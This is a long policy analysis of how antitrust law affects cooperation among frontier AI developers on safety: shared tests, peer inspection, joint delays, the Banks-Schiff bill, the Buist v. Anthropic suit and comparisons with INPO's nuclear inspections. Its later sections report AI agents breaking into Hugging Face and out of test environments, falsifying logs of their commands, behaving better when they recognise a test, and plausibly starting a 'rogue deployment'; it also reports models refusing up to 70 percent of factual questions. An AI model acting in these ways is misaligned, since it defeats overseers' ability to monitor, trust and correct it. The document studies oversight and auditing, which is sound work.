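Common test standards are a little riskier. They usually help buyers compare products, but firms can write them to shut out a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had denied its heater a safety seal, using tests that competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the heater. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar claim if it certified its founders' models with tests that open-weight developers had no part in writing and could not pass.

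OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any reported legal trouble. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) notes that they tested only released models, possibly because they feared that regulators would scrutinize work on unreleased ones more closely.

A court would almost certainly judge peer inspection under the rule of reason, because an inspection doesn't stop a developer from selling anything. The main difficulty is that inspectors who examine an unreleased model learn what it can do and roughly when it will be ready. A competitor that employs them could use that knowledge to time its own releases, or compete less hard because its rival is behind. The obvious precaution is to use inspectors who work for an independent body and report only on safety. Engineers on loan from competitors, whom INPO uses and Trout suggests for AI, would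 need stricter rules about what information they could take back to their employers.

The legal risk depends more on what happens to a developer that fails an inspection. The shared body could report the failure to the developer's board, as INPO does, with little legal risk. It could also expel the developer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, because there was no proof that shops needed the cooperative to compete. Expulsion from an AI body would be riskier if large customers bought only from members.

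A joint refusal to do business with the developer would be even riskier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI companies. If they agreed to stop renting it to any developer that failed an inspection, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott. Each company could refuse independently, but it would then bear the loss of revenue alone.

Joint delay carries the most legal risk, though the amount depends on its design. Felstead assesses versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when developers must pause, the scheme is easier to defend, but one firm's failure still stops another firm's work. A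 formal pact among the developers could fall under the outright ban.

Developers will pause only if they can see that the others have paused and can punish any that cheat. The written commitments, inspections and penalties that make this possible would also be the best evidence against the pause in an antitrust case, because a court could see from them exactly what the developers had agreed.

### Why INPO had less to fear

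INPO doesn't seem to have faced a major antitrust challenge. When it opened, its members served separate territories, so its inspections had little competition to restrain.

INPO also left the decisions that carried the most antitrust risk to the government. When operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty, the NRC closed the plant. If INPO's members had agreed among themselves to close it, they would have been agreeing to limit output. Section 1 does not stop a government agency from ordering a shutdown.

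The rule that makes INPO membership a condition of nuclear insurance seems more problematic under antitrust law. If firms that competed for customers adopted such a rule, it could look like a boycott of those that didn't join. An AI mutual like the one Trout proposes would therefore be much safer from antitrust challenge if Congress wrote the membership rule.

Since the late 1990s, some American reactor owners have sold their electricity in competitive wholesale markets, and INPO has kept inspecting them. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers because it suggests inspection can survive some competition. But electricity from two reactors is identical, and an inspector who visits one learns few secrets that would help the other win buyers.

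### The guidance that disappeared

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they judged joint projects. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policies and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and later became the commission's chair.

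In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several other organisations asked for the guidance to cover AI safety, according to Just Security. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI safety by the time Just Security published its article, after the July attack on Hugging Face.

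A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model needs an answer within days, and might have replaced its own models by the time it arrives.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is one of two statutes that offer firmer protection. It requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that loss. Companies have to notify the government of the project, which normally requires a formal contract, so the act suits a joint laboratory better than a hurried phone call between two engineers. It doesn't cover agreements to limit output.

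The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about computer threats without breaking antitrust law. It probably covers some warnings about AI, such as a report of how an agent broke into a network, but Congress wrote it for ordinary hacking. Its protections last only until December 11, 2026, under a temporary extension. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

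The history of that act suggests that agency guidance can only partly reassure companies. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law did not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous because the announcement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress passed the act 20 months later.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

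On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would extend the same approach to AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by hostile countries
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
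- loss of human control over an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weak security that exposes AI to hostile countries or creates one of these dangers

To address these risks, companies could exchange information and assistance and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and the extent of the delay, but they would not need its permission.

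| Form of cooperation | Protection in existing statutes | Protection under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | For cybersecurity threats | For the six listed risks |
| Common test standards | Rule of reason and lower damages, if part of a notified research project | Probably, if the tests concern a listed risk |
| Peer inspection | The same, if part of such a project | Probably, since "assistance" includes lending staff |
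| Penalties for failing an inspection | None | None for a boycott |
| Joint delay of releases | None | Yes, after written notice |

A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that reducing a listed risk was its "exclusive purpose", with only insubstantial exceptions. That could be hard to prove for a joint delay. Amodei has said that pacing together would let developers slow down without losing commercial advantage, and a plaintiff would quote him to show that profit was also a purpose. Almost any delay shared by all competitors protects each of them from losing business, so a strict judge might find that very few joint delays qualify for the exemption.

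Other parts of the bill are generous to the companies. The government would have to keep their notices secret, so customers might not learn why a model was late. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the things that stay illegal, but the bill applies that list only to sharing information and assistance. Joint delays are limited by the exclusive-purpose requirement, the written notice and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. The Attorney General could seek to stop even a sincere delay if it was likely to make the listed risks worse overall, for instance by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

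Google is the only frontier developer among the supporters named in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). In June, Representative Bob Latta, who leads the effort in the House, tried to attach a similar exemption to another bill. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay. The July bill goes further and would let them enter into an agreement.

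The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee on the day Latta introduced it. As of August, FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan for pacing AI development, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's xAI is now called. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their single claim, under section 1, is that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing.

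The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their deal in public, whereas most antitrust plaintiffs have to uncover a secret one. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they point out that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and that Altman and Hassabis endorsed the plan too. They also cite the July statement about competitive pressure that staff from several developers signed, and allege that company representatives had met regularly since then.

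The plaintiffs' evidence includes the companies' remarks about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

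This argument is clever but not very convincing. People often ask for legal protection because the law is unclear, and if every such request counted as a confession, nobody could safely ask. Altman's sentence was also narrower than the plaintiffs suggest. After welcoming consistent federal safety requirements, he said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could easily mean audits and safety tests rather than a slower pace.

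The several weeks of joint work are better evidence, because companies that meet regularly have an opportunity to make a deal. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body in that period, which the rule of reason would probably allow. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. OpenAI committed only to outside evaluation, the first step of Amodei's plan, and released two more models later that month.

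According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They also do not claim that the safety worries are fake. They don't need to, because the engineers' case established that a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence.

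They have more trouble showing a loss. Their subscriptions did not become more expensive, so they argue that they are paying the same price for a product that will improve more slowly than it should. They admit that the effect has not yet appeared in the products. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the companies would owe three times the total:

3 × 10,000,000 × 12 × $1 = $360 million

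These numbers are invented, but the result is under 1 percent of the $47 billion in annual recurring revenue that PitchBook gave for Anthropic. Business customers spend far more than individuals and could also sue. An injunction might matter more than the money, because it could stop the companies from discussing the pace of development at all.

No judge had ruled on any of these arguments by early October. The companies had to respond to the complaint by October 14 and 15, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on December 23. The plaintiffs may well lose on whether there was an agreement. But they have already shown that customers can sue over public statements within a week, whatever federal officials think of the cooperation.

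### Whether developers need an exemption

Felstead mainly argues that uncertainty deters companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. In the earlier example of a shared safeguard, each of four developers gained 0.7 if they all adopted it and checked one another, while a firm responsible for an accident lost 100. If joining the agreement brought even a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit costing more than 70, the expected legal cost would exceed the gain. A company lawyer who gets blamed for lawsuits but not for missed opportunities would reject the agreement at an even lower risk.

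Just Security's article supports this view, reporting that developers' employees often say in private that their lawyers are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. The article's writers are not neutral, since they advised the bill's sponsors, and they concede that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. A developer that doesn't want to help its rivals also has good reason to blame antitrust law.

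The Trump administration takes a harsher view of the developers' motives, calling their request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, as Huamani reports.

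In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse". They do not object to safety talks themselves, and propose a way to structure them until the federal government provides better leadership.

These critics are right that a joint delay could protect the leaders' profits. If the four largest developers all waited six months, none would lose customers to the others, and each could spend less on the race. But outsiders could catch up in the meantime, so a delay would give the leaders little protection from competition unless they could hold outsiders back too. An antitrust exemption for boycotts would help them much more, but the Banks-Schiff bill excludes boycotts from its exemption for information sharing and assistance.

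The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts published in November, found that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Some suggested business review letters. One warned that industries have a long record of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and preferred guidance because agencies can easily change or withdraw it.

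Agency guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings and running common tests, which are mostly legal already. It would do much less for a joint delay, because the agencies cannot overrule the engineers' case and the *Buist* plaintiffs would not have to follow the guidance. The agencies can also withdraw guidance easily, as they did in December 2024, so a company cannot rely on it for long.

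The White House has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on standards among themselves. This seems inconsistent with the administration's complaint about moats, although an agreement on standards is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay. Because the request is informal, it gives the companies little protection in court, and the *Buist* plaintiffs already stress that no agency compelled the companies to cooperate.

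### Inspection without an agreement on pace

Antitrust law does not block peer inspection. Developers could fund an independent body that inspected each of them, shared what it learned about safety, and reported each company's failures to its board. Each developer would then decide for itself whether to delay its model. INPO mostly works this way, and a court would very probably judge an AI version by the rule of reason.

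The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are some evidence for this. Both companies let them in without waiting for a waiver, while limits on speed are still only proposals. Antitrust law is one possible reason for the difference, and another is that inspection burdens a developer less than delay does. The evaluators have separate arrangements with each company, which avoids most of the legal risk but does not let one developer inspect another.

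Antitrust law restricts what developers can do about a bad report. Mutual hostages could perhaps rely on warnings and embarrassment, but firms in a race need a binding limit, which is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal. The law is therefore a bigger obstacle if developers are mainly rivals than if they are mutual hostages.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other, so they would need no antitrust exemption. Congress would not have to trust competitors to choose when to stop competing, but it would have to set the thresholds itself or authorize an agency to set them.

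## Whether developers can see and compare each other's safety practices

Mutual hostages can protect themselves only if they can tell which of them is careless. Nuclear operators can do this fairly well because their plants are similar and INPO has inspected them for more than forty years. This is harder for AI developers because they write their own safety rules, replace their models within months and do much of their most dangerous work where other developers can't see it.

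### What INPO's inspectors compare

The large reactors that supply American electricity all use one of two basic designs, both cooled by ordinary water. Their operators follow written procedures and complete accredited training. According to INPO's chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO judges every plant by the same criteria in 15 areas, then gives the plant's managers a written report and a numerical rating. INPO expected utilities to lend it about 650 employees for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from one plant can recognise good and bad work at another.

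INPO also compares statistics. One of the best known counts unplanned scrams, in which a reactor shuts down suddenly, usually because automatic systems have detected a problem. Some plants run for more of the year than others, so the count is turned into a rate:

scram rate = 7,000 × unplanned scrams ÷ hours critical

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. 7,000 hours is about 80 percent of a year. A reactor that scrams twice in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 1.75 per 7,000, slightly better than the rate of 2 for a reactor that scrams once in 3,500. Anyone can look up the rate for each American plant in the NRC's *PI Summary*. Owners submit the data every quarter, and NRC inspectors check them.

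Utilities began looking for shared measures in 1980 and agreed on an industry-wide set by 1985. The median number of automatic scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) was 7.3 in 1980. By 1988 the number per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5, and the median was zero in 1998, 1999 and 2000, according to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). NEI, the industry's trade association, has an interest in presenting a good record, but the NRC also reports a dramatic fall. Scrams rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO and the utilities took steps to reverse the trend.

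As scrams became rare, their rate became less useful for telling careful plants from careless ones. In fiscal 2007 the NRC counted about 50 scrams among roughly 104 reactors, so more than half had none. If scrams occur at random, a careful plant that averages one every two years has a 61 percent chance of getting through a year without one, and a careless plant that averages one a year still has a 37 percent chance.

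Pressure to improve a statistic can also make a plant less safe. In 1989 INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained to the NRC that its staff put too much weight on scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns). An operator who knows that every scram counts against the plant may hesitate to shut down a reactor that needs it. Pate added that statistics can lag behind a plant's condition by months or years, so INPO relied mainly on visits by experienced teams. Taylor (1989) replied for the NRC in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* that its staff were not generally misusing the figures, but promised clearer guidance.

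### Why AI has no scram rate

The nearest AI equivalent to the number of scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, might be the number of times an agent breaks out of its test environment or does something nobody authorised. A scram is hard to miss because the plant stops producing electricity, but a developer notices an agent incident only if it is watching. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents a year and detects 90 percent of them, while another has 50 and detects 20 percent. The first would report 18 and the second 10, so the more careless developer would look safer.

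This problem is real. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and California accuses the company of disclosing only some of the times it lost control of agents. If rivals or regulators punished developers for high incident counts, some would probably look less hard for incidents. Pate's worry about reactor operators applies at least as strongly to AI developers.

A small industry also has fewer safety records to compare. In 2000, the NRC set its limits for many indicators at values that about 95 percent of reactors would have met in 1997 and 1998. There are only half a dozen frontier AI developers, too few to establish what a normal record looks like, and all of them could be careless in the same way.

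### Safety frameworks that differ in kind

Most frontier developers publish a framework that says which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The frameworks look similar, but developers don't all measure the same thing. The table compares four of them in their 2025 versions:

| Developer | What triggers stricter rules | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
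| OpenAI | The model could make existing routes to severe harm easier ("High") or open new ones ("Critical") | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "critical capability level", for example in weapons, hacking or AI research | A documented argument that the model is safe enough before release, and tighter security |
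| Meta | The model would help someone carry out a specific catastrophe | No release if it would help significantly, and a halt to development if it would uniquely enable the catastrophe |
| xAI | The model behaves badly too often on chosen tests | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects |

Suppose a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but refuses 97 percent of requests for help. OpenAI would probably rate it High because of that capability, and would have to show that the model's safeguards were good enough. The model would pass xAI's test because it answers only 3 percent of the requests. Meta might let development continue if people could get the same help elsewhere. Even if each company followed its own rules, an outsider could not tell which was the most careful.

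Developers also use different standards of comparison. OpenAI judges whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe becomes easier to pass as other companies release more capable models.

Security rules are just as hard to compare. Google DeepMind uses a five-level scale developed at RAND, an American research organisation, that runs from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. OpenAI lists types of security control without grading them on that scale. Anthropic's release rules also differ, because they no longer include an explicit promise to pause.

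The frameworks also leave out some dangers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compared seven developers' policies against four kinds of risk. They found that the policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

These differences are less of an obstacle to learning from other developers' failures than to ranking their safety practices. Frontier developers all train large neural networks on huge amounts of text and then improve them with reinforcement learning, so their models tend to fail in similar ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause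 investigations*. If an agent at one company finds a way out of its test environment, engineers at another can check whether their own agents could do the same, even if the two companies use different thresholds.

Much of INPO's value comes from spreading lessons like this, and AI developers could probably share such lessons without common standards. But policing requires deciding which developer needs to improve, which is harder.

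### What a rival can test

A developer can test a rival's released model by paying to use it. It can ask for help with dangerous tasks, try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and measure how often the model lies. But the developer may need the rival's permission to test at length. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms against using them to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

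An outside tester often cannot tell why a model behaves well. A refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocks certain requests. If it comes from a filter, the model may be far more dangerous inside the company, where staff can switch the filter off.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test of one product can mislead outsiders about the company behind it. A developer has many versions of its models, and the one on sale may be the best behaved. Giving a model access to a new tool can make it riskier, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A company may also guard its public product well but store the model's weights on poorly protected computers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards that outsiders had tested.

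Training and internal use are even harder to observe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and without any outside regulator knowing about them. A nuclear utility, by contrast, cannot run a reactor without its inspectors knowing.

This gap could widen because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers might use certain dangerous systems only internally or offer them only to selected customers. OpenAI has already withheld one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. If developers kept such models for their own use, they would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but rivals and others with a reason to check the models most likely to cause a disaster would be unable to test them.

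Even a model that rivals can test may behave better during the test than afterwards. A reactor cannot detect an inspection, although its operators can. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The improvement could be genuine, or the models could have learned to recognise a test, and their behaviour alone does not show which.

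### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

AI developers came closest to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards switched off. Both companies published their results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were somewhat easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into ignoring their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions, while OpenAI's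 models answered more but also made more mistakes.

The exercise is good evidence that competitors can examine each other and publish unflattering results about themselves. Anthropic gained nothing commercially by reporting that OpenAI's models behaved better than its own. But it was hard to rank the models from the results. A model that refuses most factual questions is either careful or unhelpful, depending on what its users need. OpenAI also cautioned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

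Neither company examined how the other trained its models, protected their weights or used them internally. The exercise was therefore more like checking the electricity from a competitor's plant than inspecting its control room.

### METR's visits to the developers

Outside evaluators have seen more than rival developers have. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

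OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. When METR questioned the data and pointed out that some were missing, the company invited the researchers back twice and gave them a fuller set. No rival could have got these data by testing OpenAI's products. METR used the transcripts to reconstruct why agents had joined the attack, and concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

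METR also found that the agents had falsified records of the commands they had run in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. INPO inspectors may meet managers who hide bad news, but they don't have to worry about a reactor altering its own logs. METR's researchers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

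OpenAI kept considerable control over METR's investigation. It decided which dates and questions METR would cover, and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. METR therefore learned a lot about what the agents had done, but was not asked to judge whether OpenAI had become safer. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. To protect its intellectual property, it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

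METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to the company's models. It also depends on good relations with developers, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in again. They wrote that this had affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, but that they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the report, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the same access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have.

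An earlier METR project came closer to comparing developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine risks from the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

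METR examined four competing developers in the same month. It gave each company a private report on itself and let each decide which of its own confidential evidence could be made public. A developer could therefore learn about its own weaknesses and read about dangers common to the industry without learning everything METR knew about its rivals.

INPO also keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private, so secrecy alone does not make inspection useless. However, INPO gives its reports to the industry's insurer, and if a member fails to report a breach of federal rules to the NRC, INPO makes sure the agency finds out. Nobody has a comparable right to METR's private reports. If METR found that one developer was much more careless than the others, it would have to rely mainly on that developer's willingness to change.

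### How deep an audit has to go

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and limited internal information | Possible already |
| 2 | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of important systems, safety documents, past incidents and staff across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
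| 3 | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous | Systems, computing hardware and management, closely enough to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Most outside evaluators have had less access than the first level requires, usually the same as ordinary customers get. METR's visit to OpenAI does not fit neatly into the scale, because the researchers saw unusually detailed records, but only for one incident and over six days.

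Lower-level audits can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company determined to deceive. This matters for firms that are hostage to each other's conduct, because a careless developer has the strongest reason to hide its carelessness. An agreement that relied on first-level audits might reassure firms about rivals that were already honest but do little about those they most needed to worry about.

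Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could gain from more auditing. But they acknowledge that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, so they want automatic monitoring between visits. They also cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditors would have only a few possible clients at first.

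Inspections also need to be backed by enforcement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that an effective system needs four things: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties for noncompliance. Where one of these was weak, companies were less likely to comply.

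AI developers have made the most progress on verification. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can see things that rivals cannot. But the companies have not agreed on a common set of requirements for evaluators to check, and nobody can penalise a developer for failing to meet them. By contrast, INPO has common criteria, and it can take a problem to a utility's board or suspend the utility's membership.

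Mitch and colleagues also sketch how each approach might work for AI. In the strictest version, a government agency would combine audits and on-site inspections with incident reports, attempts to break into developers' systems, and protection for whistleblowers. These methods complement each other, since an employee may know about a danger that the company's documents leave out. They expect a voluntary, industry-run certificate to give developers the weakest reason to take part, and to have laxer requirements so that more of them join. However, they think developers might more sincerely follow rules they had helped write.

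The RAND study is about protecting AI from theft and misuse. These protections are easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. An inspector can check who has the password to a server, but nobody yet has an equally dependable way to check whether a model will try to deceive its developer.

### Trade secrets and the choice of inspector

American utilities hardly competed when they founded INPO, so they had few secrets to protect from each other. Because some now compete, INPO's members agree not to use its information for competitive advantage, and they keep data about electricity markets private.

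*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Even in nuclear power, cooperation on the more complex technologies required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

Whenever AI developers let competitors inspect their training runs, they risk revealing methods that are a large part of their advantage. An engineer who inspected a competitor's training run might learn how it chose its data or improved its model's reasoning, and would still know this after returning to work. A confidentiality agreement would help, but the competitor would have trouble proving that a later improvement came from the inspection.

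In the earlier example of a shared safeguard, each of four developers gained 0.7 if they all adopted it and checked one another. Suppose the leading developer's secret methods are worth 50 to it. If inspection by competitors raised the chance of losing them by two percentage points, the leader's expected loss would be 1.0, which is more than the 0.7 it gains, so it would refuse. If outside inspectors raised the chance by only half a point, the expected loss would be 0.25, and the leader could accept. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a firm might sincerely want its industry inspected and still refuse inspection by its rivals.

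Outside inspectors therefore suit AI better than peers do, and they also pose less antitrust risk. But they lack some of the advantages of peers. About a third of INPO's technical staff are employees on loan, who take what they learn back to their plants. Independent AI evaluators have to compete with developers for the few people who understand frontier models, and may know less about how a developer works day to day.

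An auditor that works with several developers could still teach them some of each other's safety methods without saying whose they are, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This sharing is easiest for methods that reveal little about how a model was trained, such as a better way to stop agents from reaching the internet during a test.

To police one another, developers would also need to know how well their rivals follow safety practices. An auditor could tell them whether each company monitors all its large training runs, tests its models before using them internally and reports every escape to its board. The answers would reveal few secrets, and developers could compare them without agreeing on how dangerous a model has to be before it needs extra safeguards.
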